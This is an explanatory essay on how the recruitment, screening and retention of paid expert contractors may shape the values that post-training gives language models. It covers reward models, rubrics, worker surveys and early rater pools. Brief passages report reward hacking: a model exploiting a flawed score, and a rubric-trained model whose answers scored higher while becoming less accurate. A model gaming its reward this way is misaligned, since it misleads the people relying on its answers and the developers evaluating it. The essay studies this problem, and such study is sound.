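# How the self-selection of expert contractors shapes the values encoded in post-training

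## What do paid expert evaluators do, and how do their judgements reach a model?

Expert contractors are people with professional or academic credentials whom AI companies pay, by the hour or by the task, to write, rate or check the material used to train and test language models. A tax lawyer might compare two answers to a question about a trust, and a cardiologist might list the points a good answer about chest pain has to contain. Developers use these judgements in post-training, the stage of training that comes after a model has learned to predict text and that shapes how it behaves as an assistant.

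Expert evaluators choose to apply, a company tests them, and further checks determine who keeps getting work, so they are not a random sample of their professions. If those who remain differ in outlook from their colleagues or from the public, the difference may carry over into the model's values. "Values" here means stable tendencies in how a model trades off considerations such as caution, candour and deference. If one model regularly tells a worried user to see a doctor where another names the likely diagnosis, they balance caution and candour differently, whether or not either believes or wants anything.

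### Post-training in outline

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without post-training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush, then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

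Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust it towards the answers that people prefer, which mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to measure. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. In reinforcement learning generally, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

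No program can check whether a legal memo is sound or whether a doctor has delivered bad news tactfully, so the reward for such work has to come from somebody's judgement. Models now write most of the example answers for instruction fine-tuning, according to Lambert, but leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Contractors supply their judgement mainly as preference comparisons and rubrics.

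### Preference comparisons

In a preference comparison, a contractor reads a prompt and two or more answers and decides which are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six pairwise comparisons, for four answers, and 36, for nine.

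Contractors cannot read every answer that a model writes during training. OpenAI therefore trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*, as a prediction of how much the contractors would like it. A formula links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that contractors will pick A about 73% of the time. Training compares this prediction with a contractor's choice, using a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the contractor picked A, the penalty is about 0.31 and training changes the scores only slightly. If the contractor picked B, the penalty is about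 1.31 and training pulls the two scores together more strongly. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions or penalties, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

Once trained, the reward model scores the assistant's answers in place of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues also penalized the assistant for drifting too far from its earlier version, because a model optimized without limit for an imperfect score ends up exploiting the score's flaws.

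The resulting reward summarises what one pool of people tended to choose. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, yet the reward model gives each answer a single number, with no record of who dissented or why. The team also split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups used in training, so they had learned more than the quirks of individuals. But all five groups came from the same recruitment process, and the test would not have detected a leaning they all shared.

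### Rubrics

A preference comparison records which answer the evaluator preferred, but not why. A rubric sets out the reasons in advance as a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) explains that rubrics are appealing because a single preference score is hard to interpret and cannot reflect the several ways an answer may be good or bad.

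Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to write *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning from the data company Scale AI. These experts wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria, each weighted from −10 (a severe error) to +10 (something an adequate answer must include). A criterion must address exactly one point, contain everything a grader needs to know, and have a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree.

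PRBench only measures models, but the same kind of list can train them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a small model write 16 answers to each medical or scientific prompt. A second model, acting as grader, checked the answers against a rubric for that prompt, and the training algorithm used the resulting scores as rewards. The standard way to add up the points, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it out, is

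reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at the limit.

In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to end a supply contract early because two deliveries came late. A lawyer writes five criteria for a memo of advice, and the model produces two memos.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the contract requires written notice and 30 days for the supplier to put things right | +10 | no | yes |
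| Explains that two late deliveries may be too minor to justify termination | +8 | yes | no |
| Warns that wrongful termination could make the client liable for damages | +5 | yes | no |
| Recommends a concrete next step | +2 | yes | yes |
| Relies on consumer law, which does not govern this contract | −5 | no | no |
| **Reward** | | 15/25 = 0.60 | 12/25 = 0.48 |

Training would favour memo A, although a client who followed it might break the contract by terminating without notice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the points on easier ones. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list of criteria and asking for one overall mark. That gave better results than the fixed sum, though it is harder to see why an answer received its mark.

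The lawyer's list also leaves out much that a senior partner would notice. A memo could earn all 25 points while stating its conclusions with far more confidence than the law supports, or while not mentioning the notice period until its fourth page. It could misstate the damages, because the list deducts points only for the error about consumer law. It could also omit that the client has no other supplier and would do better to negotiate.

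Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of such gaps. They trained a small model on medical questions, using rubrics and an accurate grader, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. No clinician took part in this comparison, and the rubrics came from an automated generator, so the size of the effect may not be the same for rubrics that doctors write.

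Even when a model writes the rubric, an expert can shape the reward by supplying or approving the reference answer that the model works from. Gunjal and colleagues tested three kinds of rubric on HealthBench, a medical test that physicians helped to build. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, and training with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer gave 35.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave only 32.0%. Expert-written criteria can still make a large difference. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of model judges by about 27%.

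### From the developer to the contractor

A model's developer decides what behaviour it wants, writes guidelines and pays for the data. A data vendor such as Mercor, Surge AI or Scale AI finds the contractors. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) describes how Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors and pairs them with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The contractor does the task, and a reviewer, often another expert, checks it. For PRBench, a second professional edited each rubric and sent comments to its author. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal answers, three different experts worked on each item in turn and earned between $44.10 and $73.50 apiece.

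Judgement enters at every link of this chain, and the contractor's own is only a part of it. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. That is a choice between values, and the developer made it. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters in this position follow their instructions or their own convictions. Outsiders can seldom find out, because the contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*

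For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. As models overtook the average rater on everyday tasks, human data remained valuable mainly for tasks at the limit of what models can do, and vendors turned to people with degrees and licences. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four fifths of them in the United States, and advertised average pay of $86 an hour (Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). In November 2026 its chief executive said its network had more than five million experts and the company was worth $20 billion (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The two headcounts probably measure different things, since a network can include people who have signed up but done little or no work.

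Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, and most of its work so far has been for the leading AI developers. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* put the annualised AI training income of its rival Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, at nearly $1 billion, up from at most $10 million a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites Anthropic's own count that roughly 50,000 people used its human feedback platforms in the eleven months to April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models.

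### Where the pool is sorted, and what sorting can change

This workforce passes through three filters: sign-up, screening and retention. At sign-up, people decide whether to apply, and a surgeon with a full operating list has less reason to do so than one between jobs. At screening, the vendor decides who may start. Mercor interviews applicants using an AI system, and staff then review the interviews. The InstructGPT contractors took a test of, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. Once people are working, vendors can check them with gold questions, whose answers are fixed in advance, or drop those who too rarely agree with other raters. Contractors can also turn down tasks or quit.

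A selection effect is a difference in the data caused by who is in the pool. It matters most for contested items, on which careful and competent people disagree because they weigh values differently. For example, a patient's question might have a cautious answer A and a blunter answer B, with A preferred by 90% of cautious doctors but only 40% of outspoken ones. An evenly mixed pool would pick A 65% of the time, and a reward model that fits those choices exactly would score A about 0.6 above B. That gap would widen to about 1.7 if nine in ten doctors were cautious, while B would score about 0.2 above A if nine in ten were outspoken. The assistant would learn to give a different answer even though no doctor had changed their mind or made a mistake.

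A format effect is a difference that the form of a task would produce no matter who did the work. Rubrics probably show one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their machine-generated rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, while 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. Both sets of rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion, plausibly because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. The physicians' rubrics did so less, so who writes a rubric also makes some difference.

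To separate the effect of the format from the effect of who does the judging, a researcher would have the same people judge the same answers in both formats, and then give one format to people from inside and outside the pool. Vendors' ordinary records cannot replace that experiment, because the format can itself affect who does the work. Someone who dislikes reducing a judgement to a checklist may never apply for rubric work, or may leave after a week.

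## Who chooses to become a paid AI evaluator?

Lawyers and doctors see an advertisement for evaluation work or get a link from a colleague, then decide whether it is worth their time. This is called self-selection. Most of the evidence on who applies comes from journalists' interviews and two surveys whose sponsors had a stake in the results. This evidence covers people's reasons for taking the work much better than their beliefs.

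### The decision to apply

A simple economic account compares an hour of evaluation work with the best other use of that hour. A professional applies if

(pay × share of hours paid) + flexibility + interest > alternative + insecurity + secrecy + objection

with every term in dollars per hour. Flexibility is the pay a person would give up in order to choose their own hours, and interest is what they would give up because they enjoy the work or want to learn about AI. The alternative is what the hour would otherwise be worth to them. The last three terms are the extra pay they would want for putting up with projects that stop without notice, for keeping silent about what they did, and for overcoming any moral reluctance to train AI.

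Suppose a vendor offers three lawyers $100 an hour but pays for only 80% of their time, because they spend the rest waiting for tasks and taking unpaid tests. These figures are invented.

| Dollars per hour | Partner in a firm | Laid-off associate | Laid-off associate who objects to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective pay | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Flexibility and interest | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total in favour** | **90** | **95** | **95** |
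| Alternative | 300 | 45 | 45 |
| Insecurity and secrecy | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Objection | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total against** | **315** | **60** | **110** |
| Applies? | no | yes | no |

The partner doesn't object to AI but stays away because she can earn more elsewhere. The associate does object, but she would stay away only while she could find other work at $45 an hour. If the best she could get was $20, the total against would fall to 85 and she would apply, even though her opinion of AI hadn't changed.

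On this account, the pool should contain disproportionately many people between jobs, graduates in fields with few openings, and freelancers with gaps between projects. It should also attract people who need to choose their hours because of children or illness, and people who find AI exciting. Busy senior practitioners should be scarce, as should employees whose contracts forbid outside work and people who depend on an employer for health insurance. Secrecy could deter some people and attract others. A designer who needs a portfolio to find work is at a disadvantage if she can never show what she did, while a screenwriter whose friends despise AI may be glad to keep the work secret.

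Pay affects which experts sign up. A project that pays $200 an hour can attract people with good alternatives or mild objections to the work, so it should draw on a wider section of a profession than one that pays $50. When a vendor cuts the rate, the people with the best alternatives should leave first.

Self-selection skews judgements only when whatever leads people to apply is also connected with how they judge. If unemployed cardiologists weigh caution against candour just as employed ones do, their unemployment makes no difference to the data. But because few professionals apply, even a weak connection can skew the pool. Suppose half of 10,000 doctors are cautious and half are outspoken, and 2% of the cautious ones and 1% of the outspoken ones sign up. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in a hospital, but the vendor would get 100 cautious doctors and 50 outspoken ones. If 90%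 of the cautious doctors and 40% of the outspoken ones prefer a cautious answer, as before, this pool would choose it 73% of the time, compared with 65% for an evenly split pool.

### Two surveys of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* comes from the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which represents employees and contractors of Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group concerned with the tech industry's economic effects. The other survey appears in Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to write. All of its respondents worked on Outlier, Scale's platform for hiring contractors.

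| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April to July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Respondents | 160 US workers at 28 or more vendors; 15 also gave interviews | 914 US workers on one platform |
| How they were found | social media posts and worker networks | emails to a random selection of Outlier workers |
| Women | 52% | 58% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | not reported | 84% |
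| Median hourly pay | $15 | not reported |
| Other work | 55% had at least one other job | 50% had a job or their own business |
| A finding on AI | 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs | 69% said passion for or interest in the AI industry drew them to the work |

Both sponsors had a stake in the answers. Scale helped prepare the questions, which focused on flexibility and career prospects. The union's questions focused on hardship and risk, and its president used the launch to call on data workers to join its fight for better conditions (Alphabet Workers Union, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers*, 2025). The two findings in the last row of the table could easily both be true of the same person.

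The union's sample consists mostly of lower-paid raters. The largest group (45%) were part-time employees with a median wage of $14.60. Even the independent contractors had a median of $20.50, far below Mercor's advertised average of $86. Advertised or contractual pay also overstates hourly earnings. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker with the median 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting would effectively earn $11.76 an hour.

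A quarter of these workers relied on public assistance, which suggests that many had poor alternatives. The group may not be typical even of low-paid raters, though, because people with a grievance are more likely to follow worker networks and answer a union's questions.

Scale's random selection is a sounder method, but Oxford Economics did not report how many of the people it emailed replied. Of those who did, 41% had a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with 17% of the American workforce. But few did the kind of work that lawyers or doctors do for Mercor. Just over half worked mainly on language, creative writing or generalist projects, and only 3% worked mainly on rubrics. Asked which skills mattered most, 88% of respondents chose the ability to follow complex guidelines and 39% chose subject expertise such as medicine or law.

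According to the summary of Scale AI's survey, 94% of annotators had "other professional and academic activities", but that figure includes retired people, full-time parents and freelancers looking for a job. Only 23% had a full-time job elsewhere, 12% had a part-time one and 15% worked for themselves. Another 16% did only freelance work and were looking for something steadier, and 10% were full-time parents or carers. These numbers fit the economic account, although a proper test would compare annotators with people who have the same qualifications but don't do the work.

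Most survey respondents with a job or business were experienced, with 48% describing themselves as mid-career and 32% holding senior or leadership positions. They were not necessarily senior in the subjects they evaluated, and the largest groups came from education and from the arts and media. Respondents with a full-time job spent less time working for Outlier. Nearly three quarters of them worked fewer than 20 hours a week for the company, while more than a tenth of the freelancers and of the carers worked over 40.

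Some contractors work longer hours than others and so supply many more of the judgements a model learns from. If the half of a pool with regular work put in 10 hours a week and the other half put in 25, the second group would produce 71% of the data, even though the two groups would be equal in a headcount.

Almost everyone in Scale's survey agreed that income (94%) and flexibility (91%) had attracted them. Because people could agree with every motive on the list, these figures do not show which mattered most. It is more informative that 87% used some of the money for living costs. Scale AI's report cites research by Katsnelson and Oberholzer-Gee on food delivery drivers, for whom losing a preferred shift was, on average, as bad as a 5.3% cut in weekly earnings. Flexibility is worth far more than that to some people. In the union's survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability. One contractor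 on Google projects had left a campus job after catching Covid three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and said that some of her colleagues also had conditions that ruled out ordinary workplaces.

Three quarters of Scale's respondents hoped to use their new skills in a future AI or technology job, and half expected to be working in AI or a related field within five to ten years. This is the best evidence in either survey that the work attracts people who view AI favourably. It would be stronger if Oxford Economics had also asked similar professionals who had never signed up the same questions.

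### How experts come to the work

Reporters have described the better-paid end of the market in more detail. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists four groups who do this work: professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers and other creative workers, people with full-time jobs who want a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The fullest account is Josh Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), which The Verge and New York magazine ran in March. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom asked him to change their names.

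In many of these stories, AI had reduced the person's other options for work. Chris, a writer, drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the producers began using ChatGPT instead. He then accepted an offer to write a science-fiction screenplay for an AI company, and such projects became his only income. Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties, had lost 85% of her work in a year and blamed image generators. "I swallowed my hatred and signed up," she told Dzieza. A former online tutor who had lost his job to a chatbot now marked, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking.

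Other people had advanced degrees that few employers wanted. Futurism described a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who had moved in with her sister and was living on food stamps. She applied for a Mercor project that paid $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited biology specialists and then mostly given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. The worker thought companies were taking advantage of scientists whose degrees did not lead to jobs.

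The labour market was poor for new graduates too. In August 2025, Handshake had 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications per job, according to Dzieza. By then, Handshake was also recruiting its users to produce AI training data.

Caring duties come up in both the interviews and the surveys. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, needed money and could work from home, but tasks often arrived in the evening and she had to claim them before others did. Flexible hours can therefore attract people, such as parents, who may then find that the vendor sets their schedule and the work doesn't suit them.

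Curiosity and enjoyment also motivate people, sometimes only after they have started. Katya, a former journalist, at first closed Mercor's web page because the offer looked like a scam. Still unemployed a few weeks later, she accepted an invitation and found she liked experimenting with the models and writing criteria for good answers. The work can also pay well. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. In The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), Mercor says that many of its experts feel a responsibility to put their knowledge into the models. The same article describes an automotive journalist who lost his job after more than 20 years and spent months applying for others without success. People may feel both a sense of duty and a need for money, but a vendor has an obvious reason to emphasize duty.

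Recruitment through friends and colleagues may narrow the pool further. Mimi found Mercor through a link another screenwriter posted in a Facebook group for members of the Writers Guild of America, and the company pays several hundred dollars for some referrals. People tend to know others of similar age, training and outlook, so a vendor that relies on referrals may recruit mostly screenwriters who resemble one another.

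One pay cut suggests that some workers had poor alternatives. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same work for $16. Thousands accepted. Some lived in California and other states where the new rate was below the minimum wage, and they kept working because they needed the money. This was not expert work, but people with professional careers, including Lindsay, were doing it.

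Reporters' interviews cannot show how common any of these routes is. Workers with a bad experience have more reason to talk to a journalist, and Mercor told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a permanent job when the company was offering project work. Most of the detailed stories also come from writers, designers and film workers. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes taking 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months, and calls AI training the new waiting tables. There is less evidence about doctors and established lawyers, who usually have better alternatives and may apply for different reasons.

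### Politics and attitudes to AI

Neither survey reports its respondents' politics or personalities, so neither can show whether a vendor's experts are further left or right than their professions as a whole, or unusually agreeable or orderly.

Some indirect evidence on politics comes from *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which used Gallup survey data on 17,369 Americans to compare how often Democrats and Republicans use AI at work. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used it daily or a few times a week, against 22.5% of Republicans. Over 2024 and 2025 together, the gap was 4.8 percentage points. It shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points among people of similar education and demographic background. Among those who also worked in similar occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to be frequent users.

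The original gap therefore came mainly from what people had studied and where they worked. Using AI is also different from agreeing to train it, since a translator might use a chatbot every day and still refuse to help train one. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that enthusiasm for AI alone would bring in more Democrats than Republicans from the same profession.

A preference for graduates could still tilt the pool politically relative to the public. In the data that Bloom and Makridis used, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree. Democrats made up 59% of the sample, so they would make up about 73% of its graduates. A vendor that hired those graduates at random would get a pool 14 points more Democratic than the sample, even if politics played no part in anyone's decision to apply. The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to a real vendor, partly because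 Bloom and Makridis left out people who never named either party. Such a pool also would not differ from other graduates. Whether it labelled answers differently from the public would depend on the task.

People who do the work have mixed attitudes to AI. Of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% thought they were training AI to replace others, 36% thought they were training it to replace themselves, and 74% worried that it would spread disinformation. Futurism reported that a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job. One person who had worked for Outlier regretted that the results might be used for warfare or policing, and another data worker, who had labelled satellite images, wanted to know what they were for. Secrecy makes such doubts hard to settle, because contractors often do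 not know which company they are working for or what it will do with the data.

### People who refuse

The economic account predicts that some professionals could do the work and would earn more by doing it, but decline because they object. They might think it will destroy their colleagues' livelihoods, or they might not want to help a particular company. Neither survey counts them, since both reached only people who had taken the work. The reporting mostly describes people who objected but did the work anyway, like Lindsay. Katya did decide to leave, but because of low pay and insecurity. She applied to a coffee shop, and then one of her Mercor projects started up again.

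Objectors of this kind show that not everyone in the pool is an enthusiast, and they suggest which objectors are missing. An illustrator who has lost most of her clients may have to take the work whatever she thinks of it, while one with a university salary can afford to refuse. If both dislike image generators equally, only the first will be in the pool. The absence of the second would matter most for questions about AI itself, such as how an assistant should answer a publisher who asks whether to replace its illustrators with software.

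## How are contractors screened, and who is kept?

People who apply for evaluation work must pass the vendor's checks to be accepted, and further checks to keep receiving tasks. Vendors use these checks to exclude anyone unqualified, dishonest or careless. But each check also rewards something else, such as fluency, speed or agreement with whoever wrote the test, so it can turn away careful professionals too. Vendors rarely publish their full procedures, and the sequence below combines steps from several companies.

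### From application to removal

Vendors usually check credentials first. A law degree or a medical licence is good evidence of knowledge, because a university or licensing board has already tested it, but weak evidence of how someone weighs caution against candour. Requiring a credential also excludes people who learned their skills on the job, such as self-taught programmers, and people with foreign qualifications that the vendor cannot easily verify.

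According to Angelo, Mercor next has an AI interview each applicant about their own field. The interview measures how well people can explain their work aloud to a machine. A surgeon with excellent judgement might do badly because English is her second language, or because she has always taught by demonstration. Some applicants probably drop out rather than talk to software, and those who most dislike AI seem most likely to. If so, the interview continues the sorting by attitude to AI that begins at sign-up.

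A qualification test is closer to the job. Applicants compare answers or write criteria under the project's guidelines, and the vendor checks their work against answers it considers correct. The test fails people who skimmed the guidelines, but also people who read them closely and disagreed, and the vendor can't tell the two groups apart from the score alone.

Once people are working, a vendor can keep testing them with gold questions, which have fixed answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) outlines the usual procedure, in which researchers mix gold questions into everyone's work and send some of the other items to several people. They can then compare each contractor's answers with the fixed answers and with those of other contractors.

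Bai and colleagues add that this gives all contractors an incentive to match the researchers' judgments, and newcomers an incentive to match those of experienced colleagues. Gold questions can therefore change the data even when no one is removed. For example, a doctor who loses points whenever she prefers the blunter answer may start choosing the cautious one and so keep her job.

Other contractors may also review the work, as a second professional did for each PRBench rubric. A reviewer can catch mistakes that the writers of the gold questions didn't anticipate, but may also mark down an approach just because it is different. Bai and colleagues, who were building an early assistant at Anthropic, asked contractors to rate one another's conversations and choices. Contractors who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two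 answers in a sophisticated conversation. Anthropic did not use the scores to assess people because they were a poor measure of conversation quality. A vendor that dropped everyone with a low score would have lost some of the contractors who took on the hardest subjects.

Time tracking shows whether contractors who bill by the hour are working, and how fast. InstructGPT's contractors worked on a screen with a timer. A strict time limit would penalize a lawyer who looks up every citation, or someone whose disability slows their typing.

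Paying by the task also favours speed, even if no one is dropped. Anthropic had about 30 regular contractors. It hired roughly half through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them by the task. It hired the rest through Upwork and paid them by the hour. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk group produced 80–85% of these contractors' comparisons, four to six times as many per person as the Upwork group. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the pay structure, which encouraged quick conversations, and partly to the Mechanical Turk group's willingness to take on more work.

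A vendor can stop offering tasks to a contractor who falls short, without dismissing them. Contractors also lose access to tasks when a project ends, and someone who cannot go a month without income may have taken another job before the next project starts.

### OpenAI's selection for InstructGPT

The best-documented selection procedure is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues expected some of the work to involve controversial subjects. They wanted contractors who could spot harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They assessed candidates in four ways:

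1. Researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, then measured how often each candidate gave the same label. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text.
2. Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and researchers compared these rankings with their own.
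3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. Researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
4. Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two measures and an average grade of 6 on the third. The researchers then made the final choice subjectively from anonymized results and hired about 40 people.

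The first three measures all depended on the researchers' judgement, and the standard was high. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A candidate for InstructGPT therefore had to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers had agreed among themselves. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks were different, but it suggests that a careful person could easily fall short. A candidate who did not flag a heated political argument because they considered it ordinary speech would get the same score as one who had not read it.

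OpenAI added the fourth measure because it could not legally hire people by demographic group. It wanted a team whose members could together recognize offensive speech about many groups. But the question measured confidence as well as knowledge, so a modest candidate might have listed fewer groups than an overconfident one.

The first and third measures applied most directly to sensitive prompts, where people's values are especially likely to differ, but contractors marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so an unusual choice usually has no second label to compare it with.

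OpenAI also influenced its contractors after hiring them. Researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When two contractors agreed, it may have been because OpenAI had selected like-minded people or because it had taught them the same rules. OpenAI hired a comparison group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, but those people produced no training data.

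### Anthropic's selection in 2022

Anthropic chose contractors by how they wrote. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They thought writing would be easier to check than the quality of those judgments.

Anthropic began by inviting American workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on the site. It assessed only the 20 or so most prolific contractors, who had produced about 80% of the data, by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. The best of them joined a list of "select" workers who received tasks regularly. Anthropic vetted people from Upwork in a similar way, and banned a few contractors whose work was very poor.

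These contractors largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic hoped that a large and diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks. Contractors did get some guidance, including an instruction that lying is not helpful and a set of sample answers with comments. They also discussed difficult cases with the researchers on Slack.

Bai and colleagues later found that contractors agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on average. That is below OpenAI's 75% cutoff, although the two companies used different material. Anthropic still trained a useful assistant on the contractors' data.

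Anthropic's method is biased towards people who enjoy long, varied conversations with an AI system and have time for many of them. A plumber who asked short, practical questions and judged the answers well might never have made the list. But Anthropic did not drop anyone for having an unusual idea of harm, as long as their conversations were good.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a related Anthropic project in which a small share of the workers also did most of the work. Of the 324 American workers who tried to provoke a model into giving harmful answers, about 50 produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

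### Who was in the early pools

Both companies surveyed their contractors. The "general" column describes Anthropic's wider group of Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly did occasional tasks that involved provoking the model.

| | InstructGPT (19 people) | Anthropic, general (115) | Anthropic, select (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 47% | 54% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Non-binary or other | 6% | 1% | 0% |
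| Aged 18–24 | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Aged 25–34 | 47% | 25% | 39% |
| Aged 35–44 | 11% | 34% | 43% |
| Aged 45–54 | 11% | 23% | 11% |
| Aged 55 or over | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Asian | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| No degree | 11% | 35% | 18% |
| First degree | 53% | 54% | 57% |
| Postgraduate degree | 37% | 10% | 14% |

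Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding, missing answers and, for InstructGPT, people who chose more than one ethnicity.

Judging by the percentages in the InstructGPT paper, 18 people gave their nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. The ethnicity question had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian". None of the respondents had a doctorate.

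With only 19 respondents, each accounts for about five percentage points. Even if they had been a random half of the team, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. All 19 agreed that the instructions were clear, and all but one enjoyed the task. But they were volunteers, and people who found the task confusing or dull may have already left or ignored the survey.

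Even so, InstructGPT learned from a young group, mostly from outside the United States, while Anthropic's assistant learned from mostly white Americans. Both pools had a far higher share of graduates than the American public. In the project on provoking harmful answers, 66% of workers had a degree, compared with 33% in the census.

Anthropic's select workers were also younger than its general ones, and none was over 54. If both groups had come from the same population, a gap that large in the oldest age group would arise by chance only about 1–2% of the time. It is unclear whether the select workers were younger because Anthropic preferred sophisticated conversations or because so many of them came from Upwork.

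Neither company asked about politics, religion or occupation. The surveys therefore cannot show whether either method of selection favoured a particular outlook.

### What developers disclose now

In *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early chatbot, Google also published demographics for each of its rater pools and acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. Leading developers have since disclosed less about their raters.

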